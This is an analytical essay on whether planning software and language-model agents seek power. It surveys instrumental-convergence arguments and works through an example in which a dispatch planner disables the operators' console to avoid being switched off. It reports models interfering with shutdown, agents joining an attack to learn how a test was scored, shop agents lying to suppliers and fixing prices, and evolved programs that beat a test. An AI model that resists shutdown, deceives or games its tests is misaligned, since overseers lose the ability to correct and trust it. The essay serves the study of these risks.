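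FM Logistic kept the language model even further from its operations. At a warehouse in Poland with more than 17,700 picking locations, workers on electric trucks collect cartons, and software decides which orders each worker collects on a trip. *How FM Logistic tackled the traveling salesman problem at warehouse scale* (Klimowicz and Nawalgaria, 2026) describes how the company improved that software with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has language models repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. Klimowicz works for FM Logistic and Nawalgaria for Google, which sells AlphaEvolve.

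The search began with the company's existing program. Each new version had to plan 60 real tours, and its score was the average distance travelled per pick plus penalties for faults such as overloading a truck, assigning a box twice or making older orders wait. As with the pump's fire reserve, the search will not account for any fault that the score doesn't penalise.

The best program starts each tour from a dense cluster of items, discards unsuitable orders with a quick test before measuring distances, and returns orders to the pool if they would make a bad route. Klimowicz and Nawalgaria report an efficiency gain of 10.4 per cent and more than 15,000 kilometres less travel a year at full scale. They don't say whether the 10.4 per cent comes from the 60 test tours or from the warehouse floor. The new program is now in use. The language model wrote its rules, which people can read and edit,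 and had no further role.

### Evidence beyond shops and routes

Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, reported in 2025 that in tests several leading language models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents taking part in a security test had joined an attack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that the company designed after the incident, in which its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

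### Four differences at once

These agents run on language models that have learned from a great deal of what people have written about business, law, computers and one another, whereas an older planner such as a dispatch program has a model containing power stations and lines.

Language-model agents also have far more actions to choose from. In Amazon's stock program, the purchase cost is a number in the data. An agent that writes emails can lower its purchase cost by lying, as Opus 5.5 did when buying soda. Nobody had to add lying to a list of options, because an agent that can write emails can write false ones.

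Language-model agents are also trained differently. Amazon's network learned only from simulated profits. A language model first learns from human writing, which includes plenty of hard bargaining and fraud, and its developer then tries to train it to be useful and well behaved.

Finally, people state the agent's objective in words, and the software doesn't have to calculate whether each email raises the balance. How closely an agent follows its instructions depends on its training and the situation. Claudius sold metal cubes below cost despite instructions to make a profit, and Opus 5.5 turned down cartels that might have raised its score.

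None of the available comparisons isolates one of these differences. Amazon's planner also buys stock for long-run profit, so a profit objective and a long horizon aren't enough to produce deceit, but that planner differs from Andon Labs' agents in nearly everything else. Successive Claude models behaved differently in the same simulated shop, which points to training, although each release changed more than how the model treats cartels. Claude planned the rover's routes without any reported misconduct, but it had no rivals, suppliers or customers to deceive, the task was short, and engineers checked the result.

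Two of the differences are hard to separate even in principle, because an optimization planner can't write persuasive emails without a command of language, and a system that learns language from human writing also learns about the world. It would be easier to run the reverse experiment, in which Andon Labs gives the same model the same year and instructions but lets it output only order quantities and prices. The model could no longer lie to suppliers, though it might still keep prices high, as the much simpler pricing programs did. The experiment would show how well restricting outputs contains a knowledgeable system, but not whether the model would lie again once it regained email.

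### The four questions

Andon Labs asks agents for the largest bank balance after a simulated year, and Luna's instructions are to make a profit. The rover's planner had to find a safe path for a single drive, and AlphaEvolve looked for the shortest distance per pick on 60 tours.

The shop agents can send any message to anyone they can reach, and Luna can spend money and recruit staff. Claude could choose waypoints for the rover. AlphaEvolve could write any program, but the search used only each program's score on the test tours.

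Software carries out the plans in the simulation. In the real shops, people stock the shelves, and Andon Labs' staff can overrule the agent. Rover engineers check every command before it leaves Earth. Luna's purchases don't need that kind of advance approval, but a monitoring program alerts staff if the agent breaks its rules.

The models can explain what cartels, contracts, passwords and off-switches are, and they can answer the kind of question Carlsmith uses to test for strategic awareness. Fable 5's reasoning about its competitor's supply chain is a small example of a model using such knowledge in a plan.

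## When a planner would resist being switched off: a worked example

The language-model shop agents can explain what an off-switch is, while none of the older planners had an off-switch in its model. That difference matters only if a planner that models its off-switch would have a reason to interfere with it. Several writers on AI have argued that nearly any goal gives a planner such a reason.

### Why almost any goal might favour staying on

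*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) starts with a robot that plays chess. The robot can't play once it is turned off, so by its own standard, letting someone turn it off is one of the worst things it can do. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro predicted that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would also break into other machines to copy itself and would steal resources. He calls these tendencies drives, meaning they will appear unless designers explicitly counteract them.

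Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. His argument about survival applies to an agent whose goal extends some way into the future and who could help achieve it if still around then. He also notes that gathering more resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks an easy way to get them or to turn them into something useful.

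*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a blog post from the Utrecht University research project Responsible Intelligent Systems (2018), objects that a chess program searches only through chess. Its goal has no meaning outside that space, so extra computing power would never lead it to tactics in the outside world. The post concedes that a program with a wider set of actions would be different. If someone taught chess to a military drone that could identify and kill people, nobody should be surprised when it killed its opponent. Omohundro and his critic therefore both expect trouble once harmful actions are available to the program.

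### What the theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) made the best-known attempt to prove the claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by the average reward an agent could get if its goal were drawn from many possible ones. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states, its actions affect where it goes next, and each state gives a reward.

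The proof mainly counts the ways rewards can be assigned to states. Suppose an agent can enter an "off" state, which it can never leave, or stay on and settle permanently in state A or state B. It maximises its average reward over an endless future. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three states in six ways. Being off is best in the two that give it the 3, and staying on is best in the other four. With 99 other states to settle in and 100 different rewards, being off would be best in only 1% of the possible assignments.

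Turner and colleagues prove a general version that covers random events and any set of rewards. In Pac-Man, a move that gets the player killed leads to a single "game over" state, while the other moves leave thousands of outcomes open. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore favour staying alive, though few resemble the game's real scoring.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The agent behaves optimally. Turner and colleagues note that trained systems rarely do.
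- The agent sees the whole state of its world, which is not true of most real tasks.
- "Most" goals means most rearrangements of the rewards, all counted equally. Real designers try to choose a good objective, so some arrangements are far more likely than others.
- The result about shutdown concerns average reward over an endless future, where a one-off cost makes no difference. The team expects something similar for agents that discount the future only slightly, but it did not prove this about shutdown.

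The theorem also applies only if "off" is a state that the agent can enter or avoid. Turner and colleagues say that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, with the qualification "if physically possible". They only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

### What the critics accept

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a superintelligent agent would do if its desires were picked at random from all possible desires. He counts an action as convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it than chance would suggest, so with four options the probability must be above 1 in 4. Even by this weak test, he finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or more resources. He does find a bias towards actions that leave less to chance, keep the agent's present desires, or leave more choices open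 later. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow's main objection is that useful resources may not be worth what it takes to get them. A billion dollars would help him reach his goals, but he won't try to become a billionaire because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. He also imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would only delay the delivery.

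Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the convergence claim but doubts that it predicts much. Often you can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what the agent is trying to do. For example, a large battery is more useful than a coal station to a planner that needs power within seconds, but less useful to one that needs power all week. Tarsney thinks the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A grid program is nowhere near that, so the way to find out whether it would resist being switched off is to write down its objective and work through the calculation.

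### Ten hours and a maintenance job

Suppose a dispatch planner like the one for the town with two power stations makes a plan for the next ten hours. It saves 600 dollars an hour compared with manual dispatch, or 6,000 dollars over the ten hours. There is an even chance that the operators will switch the planner off after hour 5 and go back to manual dispatch. The expected loss is 0.5 × 5 × 600 = 1,500 dollars, which leaves an expected saving of 4,500 dollars.

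The planner also schedules maintenance in the control room. One job costs 100 dollars and takes the console that operators use for manual dispatch out of service from hour 5 to hour 10, so they can't take over during those hours. If the model represents this effect, including the job saves 6,000 − 100 = 5,900 dollars. The cheapest plan therefore includes the job, although nobody listed "resist the operators" as an option and the objective is only to save money.

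The job pays whenever

p × s × h > c

where p is the probability of a switch-off, s is the saving per hour, h is the number of hours in the plan after the switch-off, and c is the cost of the job. With these figures, the job is worth scheduling unless it costs more than 1,500 dollars. At its actual price of 100 dollars, even a 4 per cent chance of a switch-off would justify it. The table shows what happens when the designers change one feature and leave the rest alone.

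| Change | Score without the job | Score with the job | Does the best plan include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4,500 | $5,900 | Yes |
| The job is not on the menu | $4,500 | Not possible | No |
| The model omits the job's effect on the console | $4,500 | $4,400 | No |
| The planner looks five minutes ahead | $50 | −$50 | No |
| The objective leaves out the switch-off | $6,000 | $5,900 | No |
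| A person reviews the plan | $4,500 | $5,900 | Yes, unless the reviewer deletes it |
| The objective is to save at least $3,000 | Certain to succeed | Certain to succeed | No reason to |
| The objective is to save at least $4,000 | 50% chance | Certain to succeed | Yes |

If the job isn't among the program's options, the program can still calculate that the threat of a switch-off costs 1,500 dollars, but it can't act on that figure, just as the pump program couldn't act on its shadow price.

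If the model's equations don't connect the maintenance job with the console, the planner treats the job only as a 100-dollar expense. An engineer who added that connection to make the maintenance schedule more realistic would remove this protection and unintentionally give the planner a reason to use the connection.

If the planner looks only five minutes ahead, it counts 50 dollars of savings, so a 100-dollar job can never pay for itself. A half-hour horizon is long enough to create the incentive for a planner that replans every five minutes. Fifteen minutes before the possible switch-off, its plan covers only 15 minutes of the savings at risk, worth 75 dollars on average, and leaves the job out. Five minutes before, the plan covers 25 minutes, worth 125 dollars, and includes the job. A short horizon makes resistance less valuable but doesn't rule it out, since even a planner that looked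 five minutes ahead could include a cheap enough job.

The designers can leave the switch-off out of the objective by scoring each plan as though the planner were certain to run for all ten hours. The job then adds a cost and no benefit. But the planner also won't prepare for a handover. It might drain the grid's batteries in the first five hours because it plans to refill them later, leaving the operators to start manual dispatch with empty batteries.

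Having a person review the plan doesn't change the program's calculation, so the program still includes the console job. The reviewer has to notice that an ordinary-looking line about console maintenance would keep people from taking over. Suppose she always deletes that job but would approve a 300-dollar software update that also disables the console. A program that doesn't model her decisions will propose the console job, and she will delete it. A program that predicts her decisions will propose the update, because 5,700 dollars is still more than 4,500. Review therefore works best on a planner that can't predict the reviewer.

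When the objective is to save at least 3,000 dollars, five hours is exactly enough, so the planner gains nothing by staying on. It also loses nothing by including the job, so the outcome depends on how the program breaks ties. The program leaves the job out if it picks the plan with the fewest actions, and includes it if it picks the plan with the largest expected saving. With a target of 4,000 dollars, the planner needs more than six and a half hours, and the job raises its chance of success from 50 per cent to 100.

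The dispatch planner has only one goal, unlike Thorstad, who cares about more than money and so wouldn't rob a bank. The only thing in the planner's score that counts against disabling the console is the price. Designers can change that with a soft constraint, such as a penalty for any action that reduces the operators' control. In the example, the penalty has to be more than 1,400 dollars, because the plan with the job scores that much better than the plan without it. The designers would have to identify every action that deserves the penalty, which is easy for one console and harder for an agent that can send email.

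### Drawing the incentive

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a general way to check for such reasons without knowing the figures. They draw the problem as a causal influence diagram. Each decision, each uncertain fact and each part of the objective is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another if the first directly affects the second. (An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.) The example contains this chain:

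maintenance schedule → console available → switch-off → total saving

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive on something if influencing it, separately from everything else the decision affects, would change the agent's expected score. The best ten-hour plan scores 5,900 dollars. If the console stayed available, as it would have without the job, but the 100 dollars were still spent, the score would drop to 4,400. The difference of 1,500 dollars comes entirely from the plan's effect on the switch, so there is a control incentive on it.

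Under their theorem, a planner can have an incentive to control something only if its diagram has a path of arrows from the decision, through that thing, to the objective. For an off-switch, this means that some available action must affect the switch, and the switch must affect the score. If either link is missing, no prices or probabilities can create the incentive. If both are present, some prices and probabilities would create it, but the actual ones may not.

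If the planner cannot schedule the job, its schedule cannot affect the console. If the program's model leaves out the job's effect on the console, the plan doesn't account for that effect, though it still exists in the control room. Scoring the plan as though nobody would use the switch, or ending the horizon before the switch-off, stops the switch from affecting the calculated saving. With a 3,000-dollar target or a human reviewer, the schedule can still affect the console, and the switch can still affect the saving. These two safeguards depend on the figures or the reviewer's attention, and could fail if either changed.

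Everitt and colleagues use the diagrams to redesign a program that recommends posts. If the program is scored on clicks, it can raise its score by manipulating the user's opinions, because there is a path from the posts through those opinions to the clicks. The remedy is to score the program on the clicks that a separate model predicts for the user's original opinions. This removes the path but still rewards posts that the user would like. The prediction must ignore how earlier posts have changed the user. Scoring the dispatch planner on ten uninterrupted hours is the same kind of remedy. It would fail in a similar way if the estimate of the savings depended on whether the operators had really switched the planner off.

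A planner with no incentive to prevent a switch-off can still disable the switch. Suppose the console is due for servicing, and doing the job now avoids a 150-dollar repair. Even a program with no model of the switch-off will schedule the servicing, because it saves 50 dollars overall, and the operators will be locked out. Everitt and colleagues don't count such side effects as control incentives. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) also distinguishes incentives, which concern whether the best plans would gain from controlling something, from intentions, which concern why the agent chose its plan. Operators who find a dead console would need to look at the objective and the model to know which of these they were dealing with.

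The method has limits for real planners. It handles one decision at a time, though choosing a whole policy can count as one decision. It doesn't distinguish a 15-dollar incentive from a 1,500-dollar one, and it requires someone to know the causal links. For a program that searches through equations, the equations contain those links. A system that learns from the results of its own actions could pick up a link that nobody included in the diagram, as the cooling networks might have done if risky settings had led to a return to the old rules.

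### Are limited goals enough?

Bostrom argues that giving a planner a modest goal is not enough to stop it from seeking more resources. He imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there were 32 and that each met the specifications, and then check again. Each check would add less expected value than the last, but the agent would keep checking as long as no other action had more. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he makes the same argument about a million paperclips. A reasonable agent never puts the probability of failure at exactly zero, so it has no reason to stop.

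With the 3,000-dollar target, a little uncertainty is enough to give the planner a reason to stay on. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that it saves only 500 dollars an hour. Five hours would then save 2,500 dollars and miss the target, while ten hours would still save 5,000. Without the console job, the chance of success falls from 100 per cent to 95, and the job restores it. If the score depends only on the chance of success, the best plan now includes the job, and the planner would pay up to 2,000 dollars for it. The original cost-cutting planner would pay no more than 1,500. In this case, the planner with the more modest goal would pay more to stay on, because money beyond the target does not raise its score.

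That result depends on leaving expenses out of the score. Suppose instead that meeting the target is worth 1,000 dollars and the program subtracts whatever it spends on the job. Raising the chance of success by 5 points is then worth 50 dollars, which is less than the job costs. The program also stops checking paperclips if checks cost money. If the chance of a fault is 8 per cent and each check halves it for 10 dollars, the first check is worth 40 dollars and the second 20. The third is worth 10 dollars, which only covers its cost.

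Bostrom is therefore right that limiting how much a planner tries to achieve does not, by itself, remove its reason to resist being switched off. He names two exceptions, a special kind of motivation and a goal that penalises wide-ranging effects on the world. The penalty for reducing the operators' control is a small case of the second. A deadline also helps, because the dispatch planner gains nothing from checking its savings after hour 10. Gallow's milk delivery has no such deadline, so an agent that only had to bring the milk as soon as possible might bring it first and then start checking.

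The paperclip argument also assumes that the agent always has something else useful to do. A dispatch program with a savings target has no variable for recounting its savings or buying a better meter, so once it has chosen the power stations' output, it has nothing left to spend money on.

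## What the cases share and where they differ

The invented dispatch planner locked its operators out only when its menu of actions, its model and its planning horizon all allowed it. Each older planner lacked at least one of these conditions. The table compares the older planners with the newer systems.

| Case | Objective and horizon | What it can choose | Who carries out the plan | What its model contains | Reported outcome |
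|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid dispatch | Production cost and penalties, minutes to a day | Stations on or off, output, reserves | Machines; at PJM a dispatcher approves first | Offers, lines, demand | No power-seeking |
| UPS routes (ORION) | Cost of one van's day | Order of stops | Drivers | Stops, travel times, prices | No power-seeking |
| Airline crews | Crew cost, up to a month | Sequences of flights | Schedulers and crews | Flights, work rules, crew positions | No power-seeking |
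| Cooling | Energy use, 15 minutes in the buildings trial | Equipment settings | Machines | Sensor readings, settings | No power-seeking |
| EO-1 satellite | Fitting in requested images, up to a week | Timed activities | The satellite, usually out of contact | Power, recorder space, ground stations | No power-seeking |
| Retail stock | Profit with no end date at Amazon; stock-outs and storage time at Alibaba | Order quantities | Suppliers | Demand, prices, stock | No power-seeking |
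| Ride-hailing | Driver earnings, hours to a day | Which driver gets which rider | Drivers | Value of each place and time | No power-seeking |
| Pricing programs | One seller's profit, about an hour | One price or one number | Software | Recent prices, expected profits | High prices; no attempt to control owners |
| Shop agents, simulated | Bank balance after a year | Any message, purchase or price | Software | Broad knowledge of the world | Some lied or fixed prices; one planned to make a rival dependent |
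| Shop agents, real | Profit, open-ended | Messages, spending, hiring | People and software | Broad knowledge of the world | Bad bargains, legal errors |
| Rover routes | Safe path for one drive | Waypoints | The rover, after engineers check | Broad knowledge, images from orbit | No power-seeking |
| Warehouse rule (AlphaEvolve) | Distance per pick on 60 tours | Any program, judged only by its score | Warehouse staff | Broad knowledge of programming | No power-seeking |

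The entries in the last column depend on who was looking. Most of the accounts come from the companies that built the software, and of these only Andon Labs is known to have watched specifically for power-seeking. This matters less for programs built from equations, because anyone with the formula can check what it rewards, and more for the neural networks that run cooling and order stock.

### Four ways to bound an objective

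People use "bounded objective" to mean several things. The planner may look only a short way ahead, have a target beyond which further gains add no value, deal with a narrow subject, or operate within hard limits.

Most of the older planners have short horizons. But Amazon's stock program counts profit with no end date and also has no record of seeking power, so a short horizon isn't necessary to avoid it. A short horizon isn't sufficient either, since the language models that Palisade Research tested sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Horizons did matter for the pricing programs, which lost most of their extra profit when the next period counted for little. Shortening the horizon changed the prices they set but gave them no new choices.

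Caps on the objective explain even less, because hardly any of these planners has one. A program that minimises cost always ranks a plan higher if it is a dollar cheaper, however cheap the last one was. The satellite's planner came closest to having a cap, since it stopped at the first plan that worked.

In *The Fifth Column*, DeJans (2026) describes a looser kind of cap, used in production planning at a large manufacturer he doesn't name. He worked on the system there and now works for Gurobi, which sells solvers. The first version of the program maximised profit alone, and its plans shifted production between products from month to month faster than factories or suppliers could follow. Planners had always smoothed such swings by hand. They said, "You cannot jerk a plant around like that." The team therefore had the program first find the highest possible profit, then choose the plan with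 the smallest swings from those that came close to it.

Suppose a program picks the steadiest plan whose profit is within 1 per cent of the best plan it can find. If the best plan earns 100 million dollars with large swings and another earns 99.5 million with small ones, the program gives up some profit and picks the second. Because the tolerance is measured from the best plan, the minimum acceptable profit rises if gaining power makes more profit possible. If the program could also earn 110 million by locking its operators out, every acceptable plan would have to earn at least 108.9 million, which would rule out both of the ordinary plans.

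The planners' narrow subject matter doesn't explain why they don't seek power, because a narrow objective limits what counts as success but not the means of achieving it. The simulated shop agents also had narrow subject matter. Their score was a single bank balance, which is simpler than the mix of costs and penalties in grid dispatch, yet some of them lied and formed cartels to raise it.

That leaves hard constraints, which prevent much ordinary harm, such as overloaded lines. But the published formulations of the older planners contain no constraint against taking extra computers or resisting engineers, so such constraints can't explain why the planners did neither.

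Software holds to a hard limit more firmly than people do. In one meeting that DeJans describes, a planner asked for at least 600 units of a popular product, a second allowed no product more than 40 per cent of the factory's output, and a third capped that output at 1,000 units. Forty per cent of 1,000 is 400, so the three demands could not all be met. Under the old system of spreadsheets, someone would have quietly adjusted a forecast. The solver returned no plan, then listed the three conflicting limits. Eventually the first planner conceded that some of the 600 units could wait until the next month.

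The limits still last only as long as people keep them. The team also turned protected limits into soft constraints, which showed what each one cost. A procurement manager discovered that a minimum purchase agreed three years earlier was costing the company hundreds of thousands of dollars every planning cycle, and removed it that afternoon. That was probably right, since conditions had changed. But the same method would show a manager the cost of requiring a controller to approve every change without showing what that rule had prevented.

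### Plans that nobody approves

Human execution can't explain every case either, because ERCOT's dispatch, Google's cooling program and the EO-1 satellite all acted without a person approving each step, and none of them sought power. Unsupervised software does fail, but in cruder ways. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's *Believing in Analytics* describes an incident in which automated software priced thousands of products at a penny each, which cost many small vendors as much as £100,000. A person would have caught the error at a glance. It hurt the software's own users and gained the software nothing.

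Among the language-model agents, the table fits the human explanation better. The lies and price-fixing occurred in simulations in which software did everything, not in the shops with human staff. But the real shops also had no rival agents to collude with.

### How often people override software

Many planners act through people, who sometimes depart from the plan. At Alibaba's warehouses, software tells packers which items go in which box and in what order. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages. Sometimes the worker could see something that the program couldn't and had a better solution. At other times the instructions were awkward, and the worker was unable or unwilling to follow them exactly. Overall, the departures made packing slower.

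Overriding can also lower profits. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) describe an experiment in which a car parts retailer let its merchants overrule a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent overall. They lowered it for mature and declining products but raised it for products whose sales were still growing. A likely reason is that a tool based on past sales has little data on a new product, while a merchant may know why customers are starting to buy it.

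Another study, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), found that store managers departed from automatic reorder recommendations in a consistent way, putting off recommended orders and rushing to order when the system recommended none.

*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) found the opposite at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. The experiment randomly gave analysts lists of cases drawn up either at their managers' discretion or by an algorithm. The share of cases completed on time was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm's lists. Suggested completion dates, which the experiment assigned separately, raised the on-time share by about 4 points.

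At the manufacturer, planners refused the first plan the solver could prove was best. One objected to the order in which a factory would switch between products, another to its reliance on an unsteady supplier, and a third to the conversation it would require with a sales director who had promised certain volumes. The team then had the program produce several plans, all within a few per cent of the best. Planners could see, for instance, that the third-best plan gave up 0.3 per cent of the margin and avoided a troublesome switch. DeJans doesn't report how often they passed over the top plan. He credits the system with more than 40,000 extra units a year and nearly 400 million dollars of extra profit, which outsiders can't check without knowing the company.

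### Would they catch a harmful plan?

None of these studies tested whether people notice a plan that would harm them or weaken their control. They measured profit, speed and punctuality, and people overrode the software for reasons related to their own work. If a packer's departures from instructions had nothing to do with harm, the packer would have the same 5.8 per cent chance of changing a harmful instruction as any other. A packer looking for harm would change more harmful instructions if the harm was visible, but the console job in the worked example looked like routine maintenance.

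The merchants' success with newer products is mildly encouraging because it suggests that people help most in unfamiliar situations. But the merchants knew about car parts, while few delivery drivers or packers are in a position to know how their software's plans affect the controls. They would need to know that to spot a plan that erodes human control.

A planner may also predict what the people who check it will do. Sun and colleagues built a packing program that uses machine learning to predict which packages workers will move to a larger box, and changes the instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old program or the new one. Among the packages the new program picked out, the rate of switching to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent.

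This is a sensible improvement, and the program adjusts its plans to suit the workers instead of circumventing them. It is also the first planner here whose model includes the behaviour of the people who carry out its plans. In the worked example, human review failed once the program could predict what the reviewer would delete. The packing program uses its predictions only to make packing smoother. Still, managers can't judge the plans by the override rate alone, because it can fall either when the plans improve or when the program gets better at predicting objections.

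Companies have their own reasons to limit overrides. At the online fashion retailer Zalando, algorithms price the vast majority of products, and managers can overrule them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe field experiments on these interventions, including one that blocked overrides predicted to do badly.

Amazon has been testing software that decides where warehouse staff should work. Press accounts from the summer of 2026, all based on internal documents obtained by Business Insider, say managers kept overruling it. El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* reports that some complained it moved people away after a brief dip in the flow of packages. One manager asked whether it understood that a large, strong worker was better at chasing packages than a slight 67-year-old. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports that managers also found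 loopholes that let them add staff hours.

In response, Amazon planned to make the software's decisions harder to override. According to an internal document, nobody can judge an algorithm's accuracy unless staff follow it, which is a fair point about measurement. newmoney's *Amazon* reports a plan to introduce fully mandatory limits during 2026. Soon after one pilot began, a warehouse manager asked to have enforcement turned off immediately and promised to explain later, and a product manager agreed within minutes. Amazon replied that the documents describe early tests at a few American sites, where managers still make the final decisions.

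The exchange is a small, real case of people switching off a planner's authority, and the software did nothing to stop them. The pressure to leave it on came from the company, which estimated the possible savings at hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

### The menu or the model

Every planner with no record of seeking power chooses from a fixed set of actions, so that limit is the obvious explanation. A delivery planner, for example, can only choose the order of stops, and no order would get it more computers.

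But several of these menus allow more than they seem to. With the choices they already had, the grid program could have kept a region short of electricity, ORION could have produced slow routes, and a stock program could have placed wasteful orders, each to gain something later. Nothing in their models rewarded this, because the models contained no investors, planners or budget rules, and the first two programs also had horizons that were too short. The narrow model is therefore much of what prevents a planner from pursuing gains through its ordinary choices, while the menu alone prevents gains that need some other kind of action, such as breaking into a computer.

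The models are narrow for practical reasons. In Laufer and colleagues' example of public transport planning, a bus may be reduced to a capacity, a route and a fuel level. They note that an accurate description of the world is sometimes too hard to compute with, so designers may have to simplify it until a solver can handle it. The grid model leaves out the engineers for convenience, and the protection this gives them is a side effect. That protection could shrink as computers get faster or as someone adds detail to make the plans more realistic. Alibaba's designers, for example, added people to their packing program's model because people were affecting the results.

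A narrow model also doesn't stop a planner from taking resources when that is one of its listed actions and it can learn by trial that doing so helps it meet its objective. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players to play hide and seek among blocks and ramps that they could move and lock in place. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to block the entrance to their room, and the seekers learned to use a ramp to climb over. The hiders then learned to take the ramp and lock it inside the room before the seekers could reach it.

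These programs knew nothing outside the game. They took control of objects and kept them from their opponents because the designers had given them actions for this and a reward that depended on it. Carlsmith cautions that it's unclear how much planning they did. The experimenters also seem to have wanted this sort of behaviour, so it isn't an example of unintended power-seeking. It does show that a planner can learn to seize useful things without understanding power in general.

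The diagrams in the worked example required two links, one from action to switch and one from switch to score. Most of the older planners lack both, so their record can't show which missing link mattered. A planner that solves a new problem every five minutes makes 105,120 plans a year, but if none of them could contain the harmful action, a million more wouldn't help settle this.

### Too weak, or corrected in time

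The older planners may have been too weak to gain power. Gallow wouldn't try to become a billionaire, but Carlsmith remarks that most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He also says that weaker systems have more reason to cooperate with people and to accept the power they are given.

That reasoning fits an agent that can weigh its chances, but no dispatch program has compared the odds of defying its operators with the benefits of cooperating. If "weak" means that the software couldn't carry out or even represent a bid for power, weakness is another name for its narrow range of actions and narrow model. If it means that the software could have tried but expected to fail, nothing in the cases supports it. A weak planner could also have found some small gains, such as the wasteful stock orders, if it had modelled the budget rule.

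Skill at the job isn't closely linked to misconduct either, since the agent that earned the most in Andon Labs' simulated shop never lied to a supplier.

The other possibility is that designers caught the bad plans before anyone used them. They certainly caught some ordinary faults. UPS found its first routes unusable, the chiller team had to retrain networks that ignored the settings, and the manufacturer's planners stopped the wild swings in production. Companies mostly publish their successes, so an alarming prototype might never have been published, but even a discarded route program could only have chosen routes.

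Fixing a system's faults in testing is more reassuring when engineers edit a formula than when they keep whichever version passes. Carlsmith cites an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to limit how fast simulated organisms copied themselves. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test and deleted any mutant that copied faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying during it. Ofria then randomised the test's inputs, and the organisms evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some still passed.

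The organisms had no model of Ofria and made no plans, but repeated selection for passing the test was enough to produce behaviour that defeated it. Engineers corrected the route and production programs by changing what the formula rewarded, so those programs had little opportunity to adapt to the tests. A developer who retrains a language model until the tests show no problems runs a much greater risk that the model will adapt to them.

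### The comparison that is missing

Sorting the cases by menu and model leaves one cell empty.

| | Narrow model | Broad model |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow menu** | Grid, routes, crews, cooling, satellite, stock, ride-hailing, pricing | Rover routes |
| **Wide menu** | None | Shop agents |

The cell for a wide menu and narrow knowledge is empty because a wide menu is of little use to a planner that can't tell what the actions do. Nobody gives an email account and a credit card to a program that understands only stock levels. The cell beside the older planners has little in it too, and two rover drives are weak evidence about whether a narrow menu can contain a system with broad knowledge.

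An experiment could fill all four cells by extending the test suggested for the shop agents, in which a language model may choose only order quantities and prices. A learned stock program like Amazon's would run the same simulated shop. In half of the runs, each planner would also get a fixed list of actions, such as quoting a false price to a supplier, proposing a price agreement to a rival, and cancelling a mid-year review that could close the shop. The language model would read a description of each action, while the stock program would get only numbered options and could learn their effects only from the resulting profits.

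If the list of available actions causes misconduct, both planners should misbehave with the longer list and neither should with the shorter one. If the type of model causes it, the language model should look for ways around the short list, such as by using its prices to signal to rivals, while the stock program should leave the extra actions on the long list unused. If misconduct requires both, only the language model with the long list should misbehave.

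The hide-and-seek players suggest that the stock program would eventually press any button that raised its profit. By then its model would link the button to profit, and so would be less narrow than at the start. The experimenters would therefore need to record what each planner does both when the buttons first appear and after training. A language model might cancel the review on the first day because it already understands what a review is. The stock program would first have to press the button by chance many times, and its engineers could watch this happen in the simulator.

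Each cell would need more than the five or six runs that Andon Labs usually reports. If a planner cancelled the review in 30 per cent of its runs, there would be about a 12 per cent chance of not seeing the behaviour in any of six runs. With twenty runs, that chance falls below one in a thousand, so the four cells would need 80 runs in total. Even then, some of the difference between the language model and the stock program could come from the simulation itself, because a language model might treat the simulated shop as a game and the stock program cannot.

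## What the record shows about planning as a warning sign

The older planners disprove the simple claim that any system that plans towards a goal will seek power. One counterexample is the software on the EO-1 satellite, which modelled the spacecraft, chose actions that served its goals and carried them out with nobody at the controls.

People who worry about AI probably think that planning makes power-seeking more likely, and few would say that it always leads to power-seeking. One harmless planner doesn't refute the weaker claim, just as one healthy smoker doesn't refute the link between smoking and cancer.

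### What harmless planners can't disprove

Some people think a system has to plan before it can seek power. Only a system that seeks power without planning could refute this, so harmless planners are not evidence against it. Ofria's simulated organisms come closer, because they evolved to beat his test without making any plans. The answer also depends partly on how power-seeking is defined. Carlsmith counts only behaviour that results from a system's objectives, so a computer virus can't seek power in his sense, however fast it spreads.

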